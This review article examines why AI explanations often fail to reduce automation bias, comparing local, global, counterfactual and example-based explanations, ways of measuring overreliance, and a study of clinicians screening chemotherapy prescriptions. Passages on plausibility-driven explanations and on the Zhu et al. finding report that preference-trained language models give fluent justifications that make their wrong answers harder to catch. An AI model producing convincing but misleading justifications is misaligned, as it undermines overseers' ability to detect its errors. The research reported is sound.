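# Why AI explanations often fail to reduce automation bias: local, global, counterfactual and example-based explanations compared

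## Automation bias, kinds of explanation and how overreliance is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when evidence against the advice is available. For example, a pilot may shut down a healthy engine because a warning system reported a fire, or a doctor may withhold a safe drug because of a mistaken alert. Psychologists first described the tendency in aircraft cockpits, but it matters more widely now that AI systems recommend diagnoses, loans and job candidates to people who remain responsible for the decision.

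One popular remedy is to explain each piece of advice, so that people can catch advice that rests on bad reasons. This has mostly failed in experiments. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) summarises much of the earlier research as finding that explanations typically make people accept more incorrect advice. But "explanation" covers several different things, and researchers measure reliance in several ways, so the results are hard to interpret without exact definitions of both.

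### Commission and omission errors

Most researchers quote a definition from early cockpit studies, which describes automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

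Skitka, in a report to NASA titled *Automation*, measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed any of them.

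Even so, students who had the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others, because the aid was right most of the time. An aid can therefore improve overall performance while still causing both kinds of error, so overall performance is a poor measure of automation bias.

Professional pilots also showed automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they could have checked five other indicators and later wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots tended to "remember" confirming cues that had not been there. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked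 more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs with simulated software. The students were told to double-check against a drug reference in the program. Without alerting software, they missed the dangerous prescription in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, but when the software failed to flag the danger, students missed it in 77.8% of scenarios. False alerts led them to withhold a safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios.

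Experience somewhat reduces automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

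Failing to check the available information is only part of the reason people follow wrong automated advice. Lyell and colleagues cite studies that link commission errors to less checking, but also studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed and followed the wrong advice anyway. An explanation that puts more information on the screen could help people who check too little, but do little for those who have already seen what they need.

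Article 14 of the EU AI Act has since adopted the term. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that human overseers can remain aware of automation bias, defined as the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

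### The argument for explanations

Suppose an AI system screens chemotherapy prescriptions and rejects one because the patient's platelet count is 60. It would have accepted the prescription if the count had been 75 or more. Platelets are the blood cells that stop bleeding, and chemotherapy lowers their number. This example comes from *C-XAI* (Naiseh, 2021), a thesis that compared four kinds of explanation among clinicians.

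If the 60 were last week's result and this morning's blood test gave 110, the rejection would be wrong. A clinician who saw only the word "rejected" would have to go through the whole file to find out why, or else accept the decision, while one who also saw "platelet count: 60" could spot the old number and overrule the system. The hope is that explanations will reduce automation bias in this way, by letting users see that the reason is bad and reject the advice.

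To reduce automation bias, an explanation has to expose the flaw in a wrong output, and the clinician has to read it, know enough to recognise the flaw and be willing to act on it. If any of these steps fails, the clinician accepts the wrong output along with the reason given for it. The explanation should also not discourage the clinician from accepting correct outputs.

The stale blood test is also a favourable case, because the explanation displays the outdated number. If the count of 60 were current but the system had no record that the patient would receive a platelet transfusion before treatment, the explanation would look sensible. Explanations of this sort list only what the model used, so a clinician has to supply any missing information from her own knowledge.

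### Four kinds of explanation

A local explanation is an account of why the model gave this output for this case. The most common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods share one additive form:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

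Here $g$ is the explanation, a small model that stands in for the complicated one, and $M$ is the number of features, such as platelet count or age. The list $z'$ has one entry $z'_i$ for each feature, which is 1 if the explanation takes the feature's actual value into account and 0 if it does not. The score of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$, and $\phi_0$ is the baseline, the output when no feature is taken into account.

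In an example with invented numbers, the system might start with a 0.20 probability that a prescription should be rejected, before using any patient data. The platelet count adds 0.45, kidney function adds 0.10, age adds 0.05 and good tolerance of earlier treatment subtracts 0.08. The total is 0.72, so the system rejects the prescription. The clinician would typically see these scores as a bar chart with one long bar for platelets.

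Methods calculate the scores differently. LIME, one of the six, fits a simple linear model to the complicated model's behaviour on variations of the case. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, starts from the baseline and reveals the features one by one, recording how much each changes the expected output. The change can depend on the order, so the platelet count might add 0.50 if it is revealed first and 0.40 if it is revealed after kidney function. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders.

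Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores meets three conditions they consider desirable. One of these, local accuracy, requires the baseline and the scores to add up exactly to the model's output for the case. It doesn't guarantee that the output is right about the patient. If the output is wrong, the baseline and scores still add up to it, and the chart looks just as orderly as it would for a correct output.

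A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. For the prescription system, it might be a ranking (platelet count matters most, then kidney function, then age), a decision tree or a set of rules such as "reject if platelets are below 75". It is often a simpler approximation of the real model. A global explanation could improve a clinician's mental model, meaning her beliefs about what the system does well and badly. She might learn that it relies heavily on platelet counts and make a habit of checking their dates. But she could not tell from the ranking that the result in front of her is out of date.

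An example-based explanation supports the output with similar or typical past cases. For instance, it might explain that the system rejected this prescription because the patient's history resembles that of patient B, whose prescription it also rejected. The example may be a prototype, which is a typical member of a class, or a training case that strongly influenced the output. Many people find it natural to reason from cases, but the clinician has to work out which similarities mattered. If patient B also had a count of 60, the resemblance depends on the out-of-date number, and the example may not make that obvious.

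A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ in the case for the output to change: had the platelet count been 75 or more, the system would have accepted the prescription. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed computing such statements by searching for the smallest change that produces the desired output. In slightly simplified notation, the search is

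$$\min_{c}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(c)-t\bigr)^2 + d(x,c)$$

where $x$ is the actual case, $c$ is an altered version of it, $f$ is the model, $t$ is the output one would like to see, and $d(x,c)$ measures how far the altered case lies from the actual one. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises missing the target. In practice a computer finds the best $c$ for a given $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats until $f(c)$ is close enough to $t$. The model itself stays fixed throughout.

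The result depends heavily on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,c)=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-c_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the features, $x_k$ and $c_k$ are the actual and altered values of feature $k$, and $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature usually varies: the median of how far people's values lie from the median value. Dividing by it makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot. If the figure for platelets were 40, going from 60 to 75 would cost 15/40, or 0.375. This distance also favours changes to a few features over small changes to many, which keeps the statement short.

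Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters with a model that predicts law students' grades. They asked what changes would lower the prediction to average for a student with a college grade average of 3.7 and an entrance exam score of 48. With an unscaled distance, the answer was mainly to change the grade average to −1.6, which is impossible. With the scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

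A counterfactual can be true of the model and still be only one of many true statements that could have been shown. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual which leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant, so a clinician who reads only about platelets should not infer that the system ignored kidney function. They also wrote with a different reader in mind, the person refused a loan who wants to understand the refusal, contest it or do better next time. Knowing what would flip a decision is useful to that person, but it is less clear that it helps an overseer judge whether the decision was right.

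Any of this content can also come as a written explanation, a justification in ordinary language that a language model now usually produces.

Labels vary a good deal between studies, which can make results look more contradictory than they are. Some radiology researchers call a prototype image "global" because it illustrates how the system recognises a disease in general. Casolin and colleagues class both prototypes and counterfactuals as example-based. Naiseh's taxonomy lists counterfactuals twice, as a class of their own and under examples, while *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* treats them as a type of local explanation. In a paper on skin lesions, Santiago and colleagues use "global" for explanations that concern the whole image and "local" for those that concern a patch of it. The safest way to compare two studies is to check what participants saw on the screen.

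### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting an output that is right. In experiments on explanations, most overreliance consists of commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, because an explanation normally accompanies an output. The distinction between commission and omission errors is less clear when a system gives a verdict on every case. If a system that checks prescriptions accepts a dangerous one and the clinician agrees, she has followed wrong advice (commission) and also missed a problem the system did not flag (omission).

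The simplest measure is total agreement, the share of all cases in which the person's decision matches the advice. It combines appropriate reliance with overreliance. The wrong-advice acceptance rate measures overreliance directly, as the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person follows the advice. The correct-advice acceptance rate is the equivalent share for correct advice, and underreliance is the share of those cases in which the person doesn't follow it. Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right.

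The invented example below shows how these can differ. A clinician makes 100 accept-or-reject decisions with advice that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Total agreement | 64% | 86% |
| Correct-advice acceptance rate | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong-advice acceptance rate | 40% | 70% |
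| Team accuracy | 68% | 78% |

Agreement rises by 22 points and accuracy by 10, but the clinician now accepts 70% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. She also becomes worse at telling good advice from bad, as the gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 30 points to 20. This gap is a rough indicator of trust calibration, which means matching one's trust to how reliable the AI is, in general or on the case at hand. A study that reported only agreement and accuracy would look like a success because it would miss both problems.

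The arithmetic behind this is general for two-way decisions. If the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, and $h$ and $o$ are the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice, then

$$\text{team accuracy} = p\,h + (1-p)(1-o)$$

With $p$ at 0.8, one extra point of $h$ makes up for four extra points of $o$, and with $p$ at 0.9 it makes up for nine. A rise in team accuracy can therefore hide more overreliance when the AI is more accurate. In the example, a clinician who followed every piece of advice without reading it would score 80%, better than either column, while accepting 100% of the wrong advice. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and approving a dangerous prescription may be far worse than delaying a safe one.

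The wrong-advice acceptance rate can also mislead when reported alone. An explanation that made the clinician suspicious of all advice would lower this rate without making her better at spotting errors. Studies therefore need to report the acceptance rates for wrong and correct advice together.

Some studies measure self-reported trust. Naiseh asked clinicians after each decision to rate, from 1 to 5, statements such as whether they could rely on the AI in the task. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* reports that three types of explanation all increased clinicians' trust in a model and their understanding of it, and concludes that explanations can improve how clinicians work with such systems. They may, but higher trust is only useful if it falls when the advice is wrong, and a general increase doesn't show whether it does. Stated beliefs can also be a poor guide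 to behaviour. Students in Skitka's study thought their aid gave correct directives about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its false prompts.

Measures of behaviour can count a person's own error as overreliance, since a clinician who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. To separate the two, some researchers ask for an answer before the advice appears and another afterwards. Casolin and colleagues describe two measures that use this design. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the correct advice, among those where the person was first wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong. A low score on relative self-reliance is about as direct a sign of harmful influence as these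 experiments can offer.

However, asking people for a first answer may itself change what they do. It is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. A study with this design might therefore find less overreliance than the same system would produce in a clinic that shows the recommendation from the start.

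## Why an explanation could raise trust in a wrong answer

Researchers have hoped for two benefits from explanations. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of studies on trust in explainable AI, distinguishes using an explanation as a sign that a prediction is correct from using it to discover a problem with the system. Explanations can serve both purposes only if they tend to look convincing when the output is right and unconvincing when it is wrong. If they look equally convincing either way, they can't help users tell right outputs from wrong ones, and a user who thinks they can will trust wrong outputs more than they would without explanations.

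### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the system that screens chemotherapy prescriptions is right in a share $p$ of cases. A clinician finds the explanation plausible for a share $a$ of the right outputs and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. After reading a plausible explanation, her confidence in the output should be

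$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{plausible})=\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose $p$ is 80% and plausible explanations accompany 90% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones, so $a$ and $b$ are both 90%. The formula gives 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18), which is 80%, so reading the explanation should not change her confidence. But if she assumes that only 30% of wrong outputs come with a plausible explanation, her confidence rises to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.06), or about 92%.

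Out of 100 outputs, 90 would have plausible explanations and 18 of those would be wrong, while she would expect about 7. The increase in her trust from 80% to 92% could easily change what she does. If she thinks her own judgment is right 85% of the time, she would back herself against the system at 80% but defer to it at 92%. Her false assumption would also make her rely too little on the 10 outputs with implausible explanations. Eight of them are right, but she would give each only a 36% chance of being right.

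*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) gives a general proof that if the plausibility of explanations is unrelated to whether the outputs are right, a person who accepts outputs according to plausibility can't make the human-AI team more accurate than the better of the two alone (XAI is short for explainable AI). This is because the team's accuracy becomes a weighted average of theirs. If a clinician is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and she accepts 90% of its outputs regardless of whether they are right, the team scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70%, or 79%. To beat the AI in this simple model while still accepting 90% of right outputs, she would have to accept fewer than about 83% of wrong ones. That requires explanations that are more plausible for right outputs than for wrong ones.

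### Six proposed mechanisms

People may take the presence of any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a general view of when to follow the AI. An explanation could make that view more favourable whatever it contains. If so, an empty explanation should raise reliance about as much as a good one, which is why some experimenters have tested placebo explanations. Exploratory analyses in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) count against this mechanism, since they found no difference between people who saw only a prediction and people who also saw a hard-to-read written explanation. But an explanation may have to be easy to read to impress people.

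Another proposal is that explanations raise trust in wrong answers because most are one-sided. They give reasons only for the output the system produced, so a wrong output comes with reasons too. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that praises the special effects and the theme but concludes that the film was terrible. The AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words do appear in the review, and they make the wrong answer look reasonable.

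Developers can increase trust in wrong answers by selecting for explanations that people find convincing. Of 181 papers that proposed an explanation method and tested it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility as a criterion, according to a review cited in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that users want to understand how the system decided, not to be persuaded that it decided correctly.

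Something similar may happen when developers train language models on people's preferences between answers. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had language models judge another model's answers to school arithmetic problems, with and without its written justification. Of the wrong answers that the judges had accepted without a justification, they caught 72% after reading the justification if the answering model had not yet had preference training, but only 60% if it had. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the justifications more fluent and so removed cues to the errors.

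One-sidedness would not explain overreliance well if users already found explanations of wrong outputs clearly weaker than explanations of correct ones, or if they accepted just as much wrong advice when the system presented evidence for and against each option.

A third possibility is that an explanation can be entirely accurate about the model and still give the user little information about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue this about models that scientists use for discovery. They separate reliability, how well the model's predictions match what happens, from faithfulness, how well the explanation matches the model. They argue that even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not show whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes, because neither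 measures how the phenomenon itself works.

A clinician faces a more ordinary version of the problem, since her system does make mistakes. A faithful explanation of a mistake accurately shows how the model reached it, so she may need outside knowledge to spot the mistake, as with the missing transfusion record. If this account is right, more faithful explanations won't help people catch more errors. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people made no better decisions with models that are interpretable by design than with approximate explanations added afterwards.

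Explanations may also create a feeling of understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how people judge their own abilities when they use AI, argues that readers treat length and fluency as signs of expertise. They also find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. They may therefore become more confident in both the AI and their own grasp of the case. The paper draws on experiments by Steyvers and colleagues on how the style of a language model's explanations affects users' confidence. The idea would lose support if people who reported understanding an explanation were better at spotting the AI's errors, or if padding an explanation left their confidence unchanged.

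Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given value and adjust too little. *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) describes an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. Similarly, a user who sees an explanation before forming her own view might stay focused on the evidence for the AI's answer.

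An explanation may anchor people to a wrong answer, but a recommendation can do that on its own. To show that the explanation adds to the anchoring, an experiment would have to find that people accept wrong advice more often when the recommendation comes with an explanation, and that this increase shrinks when people decide before seeing the advice. If the increase were just as large when they decided first, anchoring would not be the cause.

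Finally, explanations take effort to read, and people skip them. Buçinca and colleagues point out that designers assume users will examine every explanation, although people generally avoid mental effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats reading an explanation as a choice that depends on the effort required and the expected benefit, and reports more overreliance when explanations were harder to understand.

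People who skip an explanation have the same information as people who never received one. Skipping could therefore explain why explanations fail to reduce overreliance, but not why they would increase it. For reliance to rise, users who skip the explanation probably also have to treat its presence as a sign that the system is competent. The effort of reading would seem less important if people with plenty of time and a reward for accuracy read the explanations closely and still accepted just as much wrong advice.

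### How the kinds of explanation should differ

If users take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, every kind of explanation should have this effect. Any kind could also make users feel they understand, but long, fluent written explanations should do so most strongly. The other mechanisms depend more on what the user sees, as the table shows.

| Kind | Does it support the output? | What can the user check? | Effort |
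|---|---|---|---|
| Local (feature scores) | Yes | Whether the displayed inputs are correct and current | Moderate, for every case |
| Global | Only if the user applies the general rule to the case | Whether the rule makes sense in general | High at first, then low |
| Counterfactual | Partly, since it also states what would change the output | Whether the decisive value is correct and how close it is to the threshold | Low, for every case |
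| Example-based | Yes, if the examples all have the same output | What happened in the past cases, if the system shows it | High, because the user has to compare cases |

Local, counterfactual and example-based explanations could anchor a clinician on a recommendation if they appear alongside it, but a global explanation she studied last month should not. Example-based explanations may have an advantage, because real past cases can add facts about the world. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) estimated how much different explanations of a chest X-ray model could reveal about whether a patient had a disease. Similar past cases carried more information than LIME or SHAP scores. All of them carried much less than the patient's own images and records, so a doctor who looked only at the explanation would miss most of what she needed.

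### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld think the kind of explanation matters less than whether it lets the user check the answer. For example, if an AI says a maze has a way through and draws the route, the user can check the route much faster than she could find it herself. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

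The same explanation format can let people verify an answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify Einstein's birthplace, but highlighted praise in a film review isn't enough to verify that the review is positive overall. Some explanations allow only partial verification. If a drawn route runs through a wall, people can reject that route, but another might exist. When the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to the recommended exit would help little, while the shortest paths to all three would help a lot.

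An explanation might instead help by exposing a bad reason, such as when a lung cancer system highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom improves decisions, because wrong outputs often come with credible reasons, as with the film review. Correct outputs also sometimes come with bad reasons, which may lead the user to reject them. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to solve the problem from scratch.

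Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 published results. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these did not allow verification. In 21 of the 24, the human-AI team failed to beat both the human alone and the AI alone. In the other three, the team beat both, but it also did so without explanations. In all five results where they judged that the explanations allowed verification, the team beat both. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. The five successes also all come from mazes and question answering, which are unlike most medical or lending decisions. The table therefore fits the theory well but is not an independent test of it.

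Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that explanations can be useful without making an answer verifiable. They start from a proof about an ideal reasoner. Let $X$ be everything in the case file, $\hat{Y}$ the AI's output and $Z$ the explanation, and let $R$ be the best average score anyone could achieve with the information listed. Then

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

The system computes the explanation from the case file and its own output, so the explanation can't contain anything about the case that isn't already in one of them. It can only help people who don't make full use of the file. It can do so by revealing the answer directly or by steering them back to their own knowledge, for example by indicating that the model is unreliable.

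Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. In the other, people classified product reviews as positive or negative, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. They attribute this weak result to explanations that added little to what people had already worked out.

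Neither theory easily explains why random highlights improved performance, since they don't let people verify an answer or help them understand a review. People probably did better because they became more willing to follow a model that was better at the task than they were. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations often improve performance when the AI is better than the person, because they increase trust whether or not the AI is right. The two sides also define success differently. Fok and Weld ask whether the team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone, while Guo, Ustun and Hullman ask whether people do better with the explanation than without it. An explanation can easily meet the second standard without meeting the first.

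Zhu and colleagues scored verifiability by how often a judge who has read the justification can correctly say whether the answer is right. They averaged this over four equally weighted groups: right answers and wrong answers, each divided by whether the judge had assessed them correctly from the answer alone. A judge who accepts everything scores 50%, however accurate the model is. Across seven language models, the more accurate ones tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. In a small study, 19 undergraduates judged competition mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one.

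Adding outside information raised the scores, whether by comparing an answer with the model's other attempts at the problem or by checking facts against an external source. Rewording the justifications or adding well-calibrated statements of confidence did not. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, summarises an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while citing sources was associated with less overreliance. These findings support Fok and Weld and suggest that the information needed to check an answer often has to come from outside the model's own explanation.

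### Weak and strong automation bias

Being able to check an answer helps only if people act on what they find. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, where people follow the system without looking at accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, where they see that evidence and follow the system anyway. In the paper's account, weak bias is a form of negligence and strong bias is an unjustified transfer of authority to the machine. Evidence counts as accessible only if we could reasonably expect someone with the right expertise to recognise the conflict, so an operator with an impossible workload is not biased in either sense.

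The medical students who followed wrong prescribing advice without checking the drug reference showed the weak form. For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts switched from their own assessment to the AI's. Switching improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

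An explanation could make strong bias worse by giving the person a reason to discount her own view. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants learned that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. An explanation of why the aid might err increased their trust in it.

### When following the AI is rational

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be sensible behaviour. Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, with predictions from an AI to help them. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases to match, but in the test they deliberately reversed some of its predictions so that it was right only 58% of the time. The workers often followed the reversed predictions, which the experimenters described as anchoring bias. Collins replies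 that people who have good reason to believe an adviser is 85% accurate should usually follow it. In a second experiment by the same team, in the conditions where people followed wrong advice less often, they also followed correct advice less often, so overall performance hardly changed.

Fok and Weld raise a related problem with the usual definition of overreliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose a loan officer follows an AI's advice to approve two identical applications, but only one borrower repays. By that definition, the officer was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, although nothing distinguished the applications at the time. Fok and Weld prefer what they call strategy-graded reliance, which counts following the AI as appropriate whenever it should be expected to do better than the person.

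Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make this idea measurable. They define the reliance level as

$$\gamma=\Pr\bigl[a=y^{AI}\mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}\bigr]$$

where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ is what the person would have decided alone. A person overrelies if her $\gamma$ is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. Guo, Wu and colleagues then split her losses into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases.

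Suppose a clinician and the AI disagree on 30 two-way decisions, and the AI is right on 20. If nothing in the files indicates which 20, her best policy is to follow the AI every time, even though she will then accept all 10 wrong recommendations. If the files do contain enough information to tell the cases apart, an ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in exactly those 20 cases and get all 30 right. A clinician who also follows it 20 times, but in 14 cases where it is right and 6 where it is wrong, gets only 18 right. She relies on the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so the entire loss comes from her poor discrimination between right and wrong recommendations, which explanations were supposed to improve.

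Jovchevski and colleagues consider the objection that experts who defer may simply lack confidence in their judgment. They answer that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, however confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI's training data underrepresents people with irregular gig work. The officer thinks such an applicant is probably creditworthy but defers to the AI's high-risk label because the AI has usually been right. This looks like bias, since the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

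The answer is less convincing for the pathologists. Their switches did more harm than good, but that alone doesn't show that they could have known which ones to avoid. Jovchevski and colleagues diagnose overtrust partly from whether decisions were correct, a practice Fok and Weld criticise.

The objection is weaker against experiments that compare people with and without explanations. The AI is equally accurate for both groups, so its accuracy alone can't explain why one group accepts more wrong advice. The group without explanations may have relied on the AI too little, in which case more reliance could still improve their decisions overall. But if acceptance of right and wrong advice rises by the same amount, the explanations have made people more trusting without making them better at telling when the AI is wrong.

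## Naiseh and colleagues: four kinds of explanation compared among clinicians

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, tested local, global, counterfactual and example-based explanations on the same clinicians doing the same job. This makes it easier to compare how well each kind helps people reject wrong advice than it is across separate experiments, where the tasks, users and AI systems also differ. The figures below come from Naiseh's thesis, which describes the experiment in detail.

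### How the experiment worked

Naiseh and colleagues recruited 26 doctors and 15 pharmacists from three UK organisations, all with experience of screening prescriptions, which means checking that a prescription serves its clinical purpose and suits the patient's condition and history. The clinicians used a web-based mock-up modelled on software they already knew. For each patient, it showed a profile, a recommendation to confirm or reject a chemotherapy prescription and, in most cases, an explanation. The clinician then decided whether to follow the recommendation.

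Each clinician screened ten prescriptions, two without an explanation and two with each of the four kinds. In each pair, the AI's recommendation was correct for one prescription and wrong for the other. This produced 410 decisions, 82 per condition, split evenly between correct and wrong recommendations.

Naiseh designed the cases to be challenging. One sample profile describes a 74-year-old woman with metastatic breast cancer over 12 cycles of treatment. Her count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that fights infection, was too low at the start of the second and third cycles, so the clinic delayed treatment both times and then cut the dose. Clinicians spent 15 to 20 minutes on all ten cases, an average of two minutes or less per case, including the time spent rating the AI.

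Naiseh wrote the scenarios with a medical oncologist instead of using recommendations from an AI model, which made it possible to control exactly when the "AI" failed. Two AI experts and a medical expert assessed whether the explanations were relevant. But in a real system, the explanation of a mistake depends on what caused it, such as an out-of-date blood test. Invented explanations for wrong recommendations may be easier or harder to recognize as flawed than real ones.

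According to the thesis chapter on the experiment, Naiseh paired explanations with patients at random, so that no kind of explanation would always come with the easiest cases. The order was also random, except that the first recommendation was always correct, so that clinicians would not lose trust at the start. But a table in the appendix assigns each kind of explanation to two particular scenarios, and it lists a confidence score in place of the chapter's no-explanation condition. The table may belong to *Explainable recommendation* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2021), a separate think-aloud study of how clinicians skip and misapply explanations, which did include confidence scores. If the table does describe this experiment, differences between the patients could explain some of the differences between the kinds of explanation.

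### Acceptance of correct and wrong advice

Clinicians followed 50% of the recommendations that came without an explanation and between 68% and 71% of those that came with one. Their accuracy rose from 60% to between 71% and 73%. Both increases were statistically significant for every kind of explanation.

For the wrong recommendations alone, Naiseh and colleagues found no significant difference between the five conditions (p = 0.231). Differences at least this large would appear about 23% of the time even if explanations had no effect on whether clinicians accepted wrong advice.

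The thesis text gives averages for agreement and accuracy, and these are enough to work out how often clinicians accepted correct and wrong advice. With $h$ and $o$ again as the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice, and exactly half of the recommendations correct,

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{h+o}{2},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{h+(1-o)}{2}$$

Subtracting one equation from the other, and then adding them, gives

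$$o=\text{agreement}-\text{accuracy}+\tfrac{1}{2},\qquad h=\text{agreement}+\text{accuracy}-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

With counterfactual explanations, for example, agreement was 0.695 and accuracy was 0.732, so clinicians must have accepted about 46% of the wrong advice (0.695 − 0.732 + 0.5) and about 93% of the correct advice. The last two rows of the table come from this calculation and do not appear in the thesis text.

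| | None | Local | Global | Counterfactual | Example-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total agreement | 50% | 70% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 71% | 72% | 73% | 72% |
| Correct advice accepted (calculated) | about 60% | 90% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted (calculated) | about 40% | 49% | 49% | 46% | 46% |

The calculation gives whole numbers of decisions for all four kinds of explanation, as it should if the averages are right. Clinicians accepted 19 of the 41 wrong recommendations with counterfactual and example-based explanations, and 20 of 41 with local and global ones. These numbers fit Naiseh's remark that clinicians struggled to decide whether to follow wrong recommendations, whichever explanation they had.

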